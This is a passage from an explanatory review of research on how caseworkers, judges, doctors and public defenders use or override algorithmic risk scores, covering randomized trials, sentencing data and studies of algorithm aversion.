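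According to the February 2026 version of the paper, children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. This difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index that combines six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the same group, a narrowly significant difference (p = 0.046).

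These results are encouraging but fragile. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit before the trial but had not decided how to combine them, and a simple count of the visits gives a less certain result (p = 0.10). There was no detectable change in removals from home or new reports.

The workers seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. When teams had the tool, the children they decided not to investigate went on to suffer less harm, as measured by the hospital index, and investigators found injuries more often among the children they did visit. They did not do this by following the score, as they investigated about 30% of families with or without the tool and did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they had it.

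Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history and left them more time to consider what had changed. In the meeting notes, teams with the tool more often mentioned siblings and custody, or used words such as "new" and "prior". Word counts are weak evidence of how people think, but something similar may have happened in Allegheny County. Workers there began to screen in more high-risk reports even when the fault hid the flag, and Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the tool had made them more attentive to family history.

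If this is right, the number of overrides is a poor measure of how well people are using a tool. Anyone who compared scores with decisions in the Colorado trial would have concluded that workers were ignoring the tool, although it apparently helped them protect children.

The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, so Grimon and Mills estimated how children would have fared in one, using assumptions that favoured letting the score decide. Assuming plausible benefits from an investigation, children still did slightly better when workers decided with the tool, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

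The results on race are even less certain. Black children with below-average scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with such scores when workers didn't have the tool, but the rates were similar when they did. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. The gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others also shrank, but not by a statistically significant amount. An earlier version of the paper had reported a highly significant result because of a software error.

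Workers responded more directly to scores in Northampton County, where *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized evaluation of 4,752 referrals. Supervisors saw a score alongside the usual records. The highest-risk children received more services and foster-care placements, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

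### What caseworkers said about the scores

None of these studies recorded teams as they decided what to make of a score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) did, in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* They analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams discussed 207 reports, soon after the county had introduced a tool that also predicted removal from home within two years. Some teams, chosen at random, could see the score, but only after they had discussed the report and reached a first view.

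Teams paid most attention to very high and very low scores. When the score matched their own judgement, they took it as confirmation and moved on. They found mid-range scores frustrating. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described such scores as "useless".

Caseworkers usually explained away scores that contradicted their judgement. Some said the tool relied too much on old data, some said it put too much weight on particular risk factors such as alcohol, and others said it lacked context. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that a score had changed. In both, the team had planned not to investigate but reconsidered after seeing a high score (16 in one case and 20 in the other).

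They also found no statistical association between scores and decisions (p = 0.72). This is weak evidence because there were so few reports. Within the margin of error, a score ten points higher could have raised the odds of an investigation by up to about 80%. The Colorado trial also shows that a tool may be useful without such an association. The transcripts are better evidence that teams rarely changed their minds, although the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

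### Good reasons and rationalizations

The complaint about old data is correct, because the Douglas County tool did not use the current report. If the report describes a fresh injury, it makes sense to investigate despite a low score. The complaint is a weaker reason to dismiss a high score. One team decided not to investigate a family with a score of 19 because the problems were "from the past" and the agency had already looked into them. But the score is an estimate of how often families with such a past later lose a child to foster care, whether or not their problems seemed to be over.

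The team would have had a better argument if it had said that another investigation would achieve little. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the agency had, within the previous year, investigated 30% of the children with the highest score. A caseworker can accept the tool's prediction that such a child is at high risk but disagree with investigating again because she doubts that another visit would help.

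The explanations about particular risk factors were mostly guesses, and some were wrong. One team thought a score was too high "probably because of the alcohol" mentioned in the report, although the tool had not used that information. Caseworkers also expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the tool did not use those either.

Missing context is a good reason to disagree with a score when the caseworker can name a specific fact that matters for the child. In one case, the team believed that a score reflected allegations against a biological parent, while the child was staying with a step-parent. Cheng and colleagues found a clearer example in Allegheny County, where a family had a score of 20 but a screener saw no use in investigating the home because the child was already in custody. This is close to a broken-leg case, in which a rare fact outside the formula is decisive.

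In other appeals to context, workers confused whether a report met the legal definition of neglect with the child's risk of later removal. A Douglas County caseworker thought a score of 19 was inflated because the child was not malnourished and had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces". Those facts may show that the report falls short of the legal definition, which would be a good reason not to investigate, but they do little to show that the score overstates the risk of removal.

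Even when caseworkers gave sound reasons for doubting a score, those reasons may not have been why they doubted it. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that agreed with its own view, although the tool lacked the same kinds of information in those cases. A team concerned mainly about missing information would sometimes have questioned those scores too.

Ignoring the middle of the scale is partly reasonable, since the predicted risk changes little from one middling score to the next. The New York bail judges also made their clearest mistakes at extreme scores, so experts may have most to gain from a model there. But the caseworkers seem to have misread the scale. One undecided team thought a score of 8 meant that the tool was undecided too, but it meant that the chance of removal was below 5%, compared with 35% at a score of 20. The screen showed these percentages, but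 the teams discussed only the scores.

Better explanations might prevent such misunderstandings, but they could also make people less careful. The Allegheny tool showed only a score, not the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that listing those facts might have helped workers spot the false zeros. But workers might also have decided that they no longer needed to open the original records, which contained the correct figures.

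## Courts where the tool was no better than the judge, or aimed at something else

In most of the court and hospital studies so far, a risk model chose people better than the experts did. A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found no such advantage for a bail tool. In Virginia, judges often departed from a sentencing tool, apparently because they had goals other than reducing new crimes.

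### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The Dane County tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to calculate three scores. The scores for the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a new crime each have six levels. The third is a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A fixed formula combines the scores with local policy, such as how much misconduct the county will tolerate, and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go home without paying anything.

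Imai and colleagues first analysed the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues then compared decisions by the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone, using 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The trial randomised whether the judge received the scores and recommendation in each case, but the researchers could calculate the recommendation for every case.

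| Tool's recommendation and judge's decision | Judge did not see the score (943 cases) | Judge saw the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool chose cash bail, judge a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool chose a signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges who had not seen the tool's recommendation made the choice it recommended about 70% of the time. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement to 75.5%, so most of the agreement did not come from following the tool. When judges disagreed with the tool, they were usually more lenient.

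### Counting errors that nobody can see

In this trial, a false alarm is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. A missed danger is a signature bond for someone who then gets into trouble. Because of selective labels, the researchers could count the missed dangers but not the false alarms.

Random assignment solves half of this problem. Both groups of cases should contain the same share of harmless people, and each of those people gets either a signature bond or cash bail. Therefore

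false alarms = all harmless people − harmless people with signature bonds.

The number of harmless people is unknown, but it is the same in both groups, so it cancels out when one group's false alarms are subtracted from the other's. In an invented example, out of every 1,000 people arrested, judges without the score give signature bonds to 600 who are harmless and 150 who get into trouble. Judges with the score give them to 610 who are harmless and 140 who get into trouble. The score has then prevented 10 missed dangers and 10 false alarms, although the total number of false alarms is still unknown.

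In the real data, seeing the score made no detectable difference to the judges' errors, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large improvement is unlikely. Seeing the score also did not make judges noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

Evaluating the score alone is harder because it never decided a case. As in Grove and Meehl's arithmetic, only the disagreements between the tool and the judge matter. In the cases where the judge didn't see the score, the two disagreed 284 times. In 195 of these the judge chose a signature bond, so the outcome is on record. In the other 89 the judge set cash bail, and we don't know whether the tool's milder recommendation would have been a mistake.

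Suppose that 20 of the 195 people committed a new violent crime. The tool was then wrong about the other 175, so even if it was right about all 89 unknown cases, it was right in only 109 of the 284 disagreements. Now suppose the outcome is any new crime, and 70 of the 195 committed one. The tool could then have been right in 70 to 159 disagreements, so we can't tell whether it or the judge did better. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated such best and worst cases from the real outcomes, and used both groups of cases to narrow the range.

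The researchers found that relying on the score alone would have produced clearly more false alarms than the judges did, with no clear difference in missed dangers. Total errors would have been clearly higher for new violent crime, but the evidence of an increase was weaker for the other two outcomes. The increase in false alarms was especially large for non-white people.

The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an outdated language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and a signature bond. It too was harsher than the judges. They had not trained it on court outcomes, so we can infer little from this result about a model built for the task.

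### Why the result differs from other bail studies

The Public Safety Assessment is much simpler than the model in the New York simulation, but that can't be the whole explanation. The tool in the mid-Atlantic city is also a simple points system, and most judges there did worse than the tool when they overrode it.

How errors are measured probably matters more. In the mid-Atlantic study, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the model at the same release rate, so neither could gain by being more lenient. The Wisconsin comparison used the tool's recommendations as they stood, and the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges who had not seen the score set it in 25%. If bad outcomes are rare and a false alarm counts as much as a missed danger, the more lenient side has a large advantage.

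For violent crime, this advantage is so large that never setting cash bail would almost certainly have produced fewer total errors than the judges did, too. Cash bail reduces total errors only if more than half of the people who receive it would otherwise have committed a violent crime, but just 5% of everyone in the trial committed one.

Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore varied the weight of a false alarm relative to a missed danger. The judges did better than the score alone on violent crime if a false alarm was at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed danger, and on missed court dates if it was at least 1.63 times as bad. Below those weights the results were inconclusive, and the score alone did not clearly do better at any weight between 0.01 and 100. So for someone who thinks a missed violent crime is more than about three times as bad as unnecessary cash bail, the trial does not show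 whether the judges or the score alone did better.

The trial is good evidence against using this recommendation to decide cases at its present cutoff. But it doesn't show that judges ranked people better than the scores did. The scores could rank people well and still lead to too much cash bail if the county's formula sets the cutoff too low.

The decision was also about cash bail rather than detention. Someone who pays bail goes free and can still miss court or commit a crime. The earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues distinguished people whom cash bail would keep out of trouble from people who would get into trouble either way. The later analysis counts cash bail as correct for both groups, although it does no good for the second group.

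The studies also dealt differently with missing outcomes. Angelova and colleagues estimated what jailed defendants would have done by extending a line fitted to judges' records. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoided that kind of assumption, which makes their finding of more false alarms well supported. But they could often give only a range of estimates, so their inconclusive result for total errors could hide a real advantage on either side.

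When the outcome was any new crime, the best simple rule for combining judge and tool was to show judges the score only when both numerical scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. Even this rule would have prevented only about one error per 100 cases.

### Virginia's sentencing tool

A sentencing judge may consider punishment and mercy as well as risk, so her overrides are harder to interpret than a bail judge's. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a tool that Virginia introduced statewide in July 2002. Most of the detailed figures here come from their 2019 working paper of the same title.

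Virginia had abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison space, it wanted to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders to probation or another lighter punishment. The state's sentencing commission used the records of 1,500 offenders to build a points system that predicts whether an offender will be convicted of a new felony within three years of returning to the community. The system applies to people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who would go to jail or prison under the sentencing guidelines. If someone scores below a cutoff, the judge sees a ticked box on the front sheet recommending an alternative punishment.

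Age has a large effect on the score. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while having been in jail or prison five or more times as an adult adds only 9.

The recommendations influenced sentences. People just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than people just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so the recommendation is the likely cause. But judges diverted only 44% of the people the tool recommended for diversion. Prosecutors share responsibility for these decisions, because nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, many after a plea bargain.

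Stevenson and Doleac estimated the tool's overall effect by comparing changes in sentences for eligible offenders with changes for offenders the tool did not cover. The tool did not reduce incarceration, even though it could only recommend leniency. Judges apparently treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason for jail, so harsher sentences for high scorers offset the more lenient sentences for low scorers.

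This shift did not detectably reduce reoffending, even though it moved jail and prison places from safer people to more dangerous ones. The *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published article estimates that new felony convictions within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.5.

One possible reason is that the tool was a weak predictor. Its AUC was 0.579, only a little better than chance. The researchers note that it covers only people with similar, fairly minor offences, who are hard to rank. Their own more complicated model, which used a wider range of facts, reached just 0.591. Even judges who always followed the tool might not have reduced reoffending by much. The data don't support another possible reason, that jail makes people more likely to offend later. People just above the cutoff were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge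 within three years of sentencing, probably in part because they spent more of that time locked up.

A separate tool for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, but after Virginia introduced it, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences became about 24% shorter. Several judges told the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends does a judge more damage than needlessly jailing someone harmless. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from blame for leniency they already favoured.

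The nonviolent tool's influence faded. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and usually too small to detect after that. Judges diverted 45–50% of low-risk offenders in the early years and 35–40% by 2017. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges may not have found the tool useful, or that the early training and novelty wore off. In another study they cite, one judge said of the tool, "I also don't go to psychics". Such scepticism is weak evidence about the tool's accuracy, because judges get so little feedback.

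### Leniency that is not a prediction error

Judges' departures from the tool varied with the defendant's age. Judges were 6–7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. This was true whether or not the tool recommended diversion.

After the tool arrived, the incarceration rate of young defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older ones. In a simulation where judges always followed the tool, the relative increase was 15 points. The published article concludes that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for the young. In the appendix, however, overall incarceration fell by 19 percentage points under one definition of strict adherence and rose under another.

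A short calculation shows why leniency towards the young need not be a mistake about risk. Let r be the chance that an offender commits a new crime if diverted, h the harm that jail would prevent in that case, and c the harm that jail itself does. A judge who weighs these will choose jail when

r × h > c, which is the same as r > c / h.

If she thinks that jail does more harm to a 20-year-old, or that he deserves less blame, her c is higher for him and so is her cutoff. Suppose her cutoff is 45% for people under 23 and 30% for everyone else. She diverts a 20-year-old with a 40% risk and jails a 45-year-old with a 35% risk. She may know both risks exactly, in which case a more accurate score would not change either decision, but anyone who treats the decisions as predictions will think she ranked their risks in the wrong order.

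Her leniency still leads to more crime. In 100 such pairs, about five more people commit new crimes if she diverts the younger offender rather than the older one. Whether to accept that increase is a question about punishment that can't be settled with a risk model.

Some of the judges may instead have believed that young offenders were less dangerous than the score suggested, which would be a prediction error. Stevenson and Doleac think this is unlikely to be the main reason, because American law has long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Every state has separate courts for minors, and several have milder rules for adults up to 21 or 25. Mercy is therefore a plausible explanation, but we can't tell from decisions alone what a judge believed.

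Stevenson and Doleac argue that judges' reluctance to jail young people may also have led earlier studies, including the New York simulation, to overestimate judges' prediction errors. This reluctance can't fully explain the errors found in New York, because Rambachan and Ludwig's test there allowed judges to use different cutoffs for defendants of different ages and races, and at least a fifth of the judges still failed it.

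### How a second aim can hide prejudice

By the same calculation, one could also excuse a judge who sets a higher cutoff for white defendants than for Black ones. She may estimate every risk correctly, so a test for prediction errors would not detect the difference in cutoffs. Showing that an override serves another aim is therefore not enough to justify it.

In Virginia, some departures are much easier to defend than others. The appendix compares people with the same risk score and recommended sentence, and allows for differences between judges. Defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older ones, and women's sentences were about 12% shorter than men's. Black defendants' sentences were about 13% longer. The comparison also accounts for age, sex, employment, marital status and a second risk estimate that included race as a predictor. So neither leniency toward young defendants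 nor a higher predicted risk among Black defendants seems to explain the racial gap. Facts missing from the data, such as the quality of the defence lawyer, might explain some of it.

The tool did not detectably change racial gaps across the state, but the margin of error does not rule out an increase of up to 12% in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants' sentences. In the half of the courts that seemed to respond most to the tool, this relative increase was about 17%. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more willing to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with high-scoring Black ones. The 17% estimate is less certain than it looks, because chance partly determined which courts seemed most responsive.

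Courts can check a stated aim more easily than an unstated one. If judges say they override the score out of mercy for the young, young Black and young white defendants with the same scores should benefit about equally. A large difference would suggest that youth was not the only reason.

### Untrained people and COMPAS

The Wisconsin and Virginia studies both tested simple points systems. Dressel and Farid (2018) challenged risk models more broadly in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. They compared the predictions of COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, with those of people recruited online who had little or no experience of criminal justice.

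Four hundred participants each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants in Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave sex, age, current charge and the numbers of adult and juvenile offences. Participants were right 62% of the time and the risk tool COMPAS 65%. A simple formula using only two facts about each defendant did about as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. In Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), Dressel said that the results cast doubt on the whole effort to predict reoffending.

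That conclusion goes too far. If people can match a model using a few well-chosen facts, those facts are informative. The result doesn't show how well judges would predict from a real case file. The experiment also made learning unusually easy, because participants found out after each prediction whether it was right.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 645 people and changed these conditions. They randomly chose which participants received feedback. They also added three sets of cases in which reoffending was less common. In two of these sets, some participants read longer descriptions that included details such as work and drug use.

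On the original cases, participants again did about as well as COMPAS. They were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it, against 65% for COMPAS, so feedback can't explain much of the original tie. The reoffending rate of 48% mattered more, because people who expected about half of these defendants to reoffend were nearly right.

The gap was much larger when participants had to predict violent crime, which only 11% of the defendants went on to commit. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, participants with feedback 83% and participants without it 60%. Predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime would also have been right 89% of the time. The participants did worse because they greatly overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare the outcome was. This is the neglect of base rates that Kahneman and Tversky described, and feedback partly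 corrected it.

Longer descriptions gave the models another advantage, because the extra facts helped a statistical model rank people by risk but did not change how well participants did so. In one set of cases, the half of offenders whom participants considered riskiest included 58% of those who went back to prison or jail, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The highest-scoring half on an existing risk tool included 74%, and the highest-scoring half on the researchers' own model included 80%.

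Judges usually work with long files and little feedback, which is closer to the conditions in which the models did best. But none of the participants were judges, and none met the defendant. Even the longer descriptions contained only facts that the existing tool used. The experiments show that people make poor use of recorded facts, but not whether a judge would learn something useful in the courtroom.

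Lin and colleagues suggest that courts record judges' own risk estimates and regularly tell the judges what happened to the people they judged. In the experiments, feedback made participants less likely to predict reoffending when it was rare. The researchers expect feedback to help judges who overestimate risk in general, but think it would be harder to teach judges to tell which defendants are more dangerous.

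## Why people decline to use a better predictor

Even good feedback may not persuade an expert who distrusts formulas. Grove and Meehl were already responding to such clinicians in 1996. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) popularized the term for this reluctance. It reports five experiments in which people could bet on a model or on a person who predicted less well.

### Betting against a model after seeing it err

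In the first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read eight facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each applicant's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made its predictions from the same eight facts.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned the right answer after each. A second saw the model's predictions and the right answers, a third saw the model's predictions alongside their own, and the fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more applicants, at a dollar for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

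On average, participants would have earned $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on their own predictions. But those who had seen the model's predictions were much less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing their own errors, which were usually larger than the model's, did not significantly discourage people from betting on themselves.

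The effect also appeared when people chose between the model and another participant. It appeared again when the task was changed to ranking American states by number of airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better.

The effect was weaker where the model's advantage was plainer. The published test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.38 between having seen both sets of predictions and betting on oneself in the first experiment, but only about 0.15 in the larger airline experiment, which had 1,036 participants. Among airline participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen its predictions bet on it, as did 55% of those who had.

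These bets differ from overrides in two ways. Participants had no private information, although they rated themselves better than the model at detecting exceptions among the applicants. They also had to use one method for all their predictions, while a judge can follow a risk model in most cases and depart from it in a few. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its predictions even slightly. People therefore seem to avoid algorithms partly because they dislike giving up all control.

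### When people prefer the algorithm

Four years later, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported nearly the opposite. In its six experiments, people made estimates about an image, forecast the popularity of songs, or predicted whether one person would be attracted to another. Lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

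The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had not seen the model's predictions also had more confidence in the model than in human judgement. That difference disappeared only after people saw the model err. Both teams also found that people favour an algorithm less when the alternative is their own judgement rather than a stranger's.

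Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. An experiment that Arkes, Dawes and Christensen published in 1986 also found that people who knew more about a subject used a formula less and predicted worse. Experienced people may discount advice from anyone, so these findings don't necessarily show a dislike of algorithms.

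Later research has not settled on one answer. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reviews studies in which investors cared about returns and not about whether a person or an algorithm managed their money, but people hesitated to delegate moral decisions to a machine and trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. In Antoniou's own experiment, participants judged whether answers to economic questions were correct, and were no harsher on answers they believed came from chatbots than on those they believed came from economists. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people across a range of settings were about equally divided between a human decision maker and an algorithm.

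People are most likely to be averse to an algorithm when they have seen it err, when it competes with their own judgement, when they are experienced, and when the decision has a moral side. All four conditions can apply to a judge given a risk score. So although the evidence no longer supports the claim that people dislike algorithms in general, the milder aversion found among lay people is little reason to expect judges to welcome risk scores.

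### How much of the aversion is a mistake?

Antoniou distinguishes aversion that comes from beliefs about an algorithm's ability from aversion that comes from taste. In a simplified form of the model, a person accepts an answer when

expected quality, given the evidence and the source ≥ dislike of using that source.

Clear information about an algorithm's performance should remove people's aversion to it if they avoid it because of what they believe about that performance. But if they just dislike using algorithms, they will still avoid one that they know to be better.

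Dietvorst and colleagues' data contain good evidence that people hold mistaken beliefs about a model's accuracy. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen both the model's predictions and their own thought that the model was wrong by 6.5 ranks on average and that they were wrong by 8.3. They were right about their own error, but the model's was only 4.4. People without any practice estimated the model's error at 5.1, so experience of the model made beliefs about its average error less accurate.

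Seeing the model's predictions also made people's expectations more realistic. People without practice expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had seen its predictions expected about 15. It actually got about 6. Some of the loss of confidence was therefore justified, but that does not justify choosing a worse predictor.

Participants also had little evidence for judging the model, and a bail judge's feedback is even poorer. In the first experiment, participants saw the results one applicant at a time. Over 15 applicants, the model's average error was 3.5 percentiles smaller than theirs, but this advantage varied so much between participants (standard deviation 6.1) that only 61 of the 90 who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. If all that variation were luck, a participant would have needed about 180 predictions for the model's advantage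 to reach twice its standard error.

There can even be good reason to forgive a person more readily than a model. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 5% chance that its new risk model is badly suited to local records. An unsuitable model would give absurd scores in 20% of cases and a sound one in 1%. After a single absurd score, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the model is unsuitable at

(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 51%.

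Suppose there is also a 5% chance that a new colleague is incompetent. An incompetent colleague makes absurd judgements in 20% of cases, and a competent one in 10%, because people get tired and distracted. The same calculation shows that one absurd judgement raises the chance that the colleague is incompetent to only about 10%. Human errors are partly noise and may not recur, whereas a model will repeat its error whenever it gets the same facts.

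This defence applies only when the error is gross, and a single arrest of a low-risk defendant is not a gross error. It also doesn't apply to the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study, whose model made ordinary errors on the task it was designed for. It would have applied to a call screener in Allegheny County who saw a low score for a family with a long record, because she had evidence of a fault in that particular case.

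### The learning trap

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows mathematically that experts may never find out whether a model is better than they are, however many cases they see and even if they have nothing against machines. The result concerns someone who learns whether the machine was right only if she acts, such as a doctor who must order a biopsy to find out.

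An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A doctor sees 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer. She knows her machine is either good or poor, but not which. A good machine flags 90% of patients with cancer and 10% of healthy ones, while a poor one flags 70% and 20%. Her own judgement is more accurate than a poor machine but less accurate than a good one. The machine is good, and she begins by ordering a biopsy for everyone it flags.

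| Machine's result | Patients | Does the doctor find out? | Effect of each case on the odds that the machine is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, has cancer | 90 | Yes | × 1.29 (90% ÷ 70%) |
| Flagged, healthy | 90 | Yes | × 0.5 (10% ÷ 20%) |
| Cleared, healthy | 810 | No | × 1.125 (90% ÷ 80%) |
| Cleared, has cancer | 10 | No | × 0.33 (10% ÷ 30%) |

Each needless biopsy lowers her trust more than each discovered cancer raises it, so she comes to believe the machine is poor. All 1,000 cases would clearly show that it is good, but most of the evidence in its favour comes from the 810 healthy people it cleared, and she never checks them.

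Once her trust is low enough, she goes back to ordering biopsies for the patients she suspects herself. These biopsies test the machine both when it agrees with her and when it disagrees. A good machine does well, so she begins to trust and follow it again, until the needless biopsies again make her trust it less. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if the disease is rare enough, which in the example means fewer than about 23% of patients have it. If the disease is more common, she may end up permanently trusting a machine that is worse than she is.

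Overriding a model can also hide the evidence needed to judge the override. If the model recommends a biopsy and the doctor decides against it, she does not find out whether the biopsy was needed. A bail judge has the same problem whenever she jails someone, whether she is overriding the model or following it.

The result depends on the assumption that people learn only from the cases they check. The doctor could have resolved her doubt about the machine by noticing that half of her 180 biopsies found cancer, since a poor machine would have led to 250 biopsies and only 70 cancers. De Véricourt and Gurkan did not test whether real doctors reason this way. Still, their model offers an explanation for lasting doubt that doesn't involve prejudice against machines. In a summary by ESMT Berlin, the business school where both work, Gurkan says people need to learn from machines constantly, not just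 selectively. For the doctor, that could mean following up some of the patients the machine cleared.

### Public defenders who left the software unused

Some professionals barely try a better predictor. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave American public defenders software that predicted a client's sentence. The software predicts a court's decision rather than a client's behaviour, so it is not a risk model in the usual sense. But a lawyer with a better idea of the likely sentence could, for example, give better advice on a plea bargain.

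The defenders had expressed strong interest in the software beforehand, and tests showed that it predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentences.

In interviews, defenders said they were reluctant to change how they worked for a benefit they doubted. Some distrusted the algorithm because it lacked some of the information they had. The software's design also raised ethical questions that reduced their trust in it.

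The common objection that a model lacks information people have was a poor reason for the defenders to ignore the software. Their predictions were less accurate even though they knew more, and they could have started from the software's prediction and adjusted it for what they knew about the client. Reluctance to change a routine is easier to defend. A busy lawyer has to spend time on new software before finding out whether it helps, and a more accurate prediction is of little use if it would not change what she does for the client.

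The experiment also shows that a professional's stated interest in a tool is a poor guide to whether she will use it. The defenders hardly used the software, so most of them can't have abandoned it after seeing it make many mistakes, which is the cause Dietvorst and colleagues emphasise.

### A tool that told Pennsylvania's judges very little

The design of a tool and the way an agency introduces it can also give people good reason to ignore it. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people in Pennsylvania, 15 of them criminal court judges, about a sentencing tool the state introduced in July 2020. Only two judges regularly consulted it, and neither could remember a case where it changed what they did.

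The tool adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions to estimate the risk of a new conviction within three years of release from prison. An early version would have shown judges the score and how it compared with other people's. The state's sentencing commission then received more than 100 public comments, most of them hostile and many raising concerns about racial bias. It removed the most controversial parts one by one. In the final version, the judge sees "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between.

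The label is a suggestion that the judge order a report on the defendant before sentencing. The judges had settled habits about when to order one and did not want to change them. Nearly half thought the reports unhelpful, because in many counties they contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more, so ordering one for a low-risk defendant might keep him in jail longer than his sentence would.

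Many judges also knew little about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the sentencing form. One did not believe the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. Commission staff said the pandemic had disrupted their plans to train judges.

Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms cannot explain this. Most of the judges wanted more data when sentencing, and a small majority supported using risk tools at some stage of the criminal process. Of the four who actively promoted such tools, only one regularly consulted this one.

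Some judges did object to algorithms more generally. About half worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Seven thought their own sentencing was better than other judges', though they probably had little evidence for this. But these objections mostly came up later in the interviews, when Pruss asked about other concerns.

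Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, and Pruss has campaigned against such technology. But the commission's own figures support the main finding, since judges ordered reports no more often after the tool was introduced. The tool they ignored was also hardly a better predictor. A judge can learn almost nothing about risk from a label that covers both the safest and the most dangerous defendants, unless she can already tell which kind she has. Counting the judges' decisions as algorithm aversion would blame them for a weakness of the tool.

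### Blame and bail in Kentucky

A judge can also believe a risk score but not act on it because she expects to be blamed if something goes wrong. In the Kentucky study, Albright separated a recommendation from the prediction behind it.

Judges there decided on bail over the phone, usually within a day of the arrest. From March 2011, a court officer could tell them whether the defendant's risk of misconduct was low, moderate or high according to a checklist. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. The law did not change how officers calculated the ratings. If judges used the ratings only as information about risk, the recommendation should have made no difference to their decisions.

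After the law, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Part of the change may have come from another provision, which required judges to consider the risk rating, though Albright estimates that they were already using it in about 80% of cases.

To allow for this, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the 14-point cutoff between moderate and high risk. Before the law, those just below it were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Afterwards, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The recommendation accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points of the increase, depending on how much the ratings themselves affected judges. This is a rise of 30–40% relative to the 16% of defendants just above the cutoff who avoided money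 bail.

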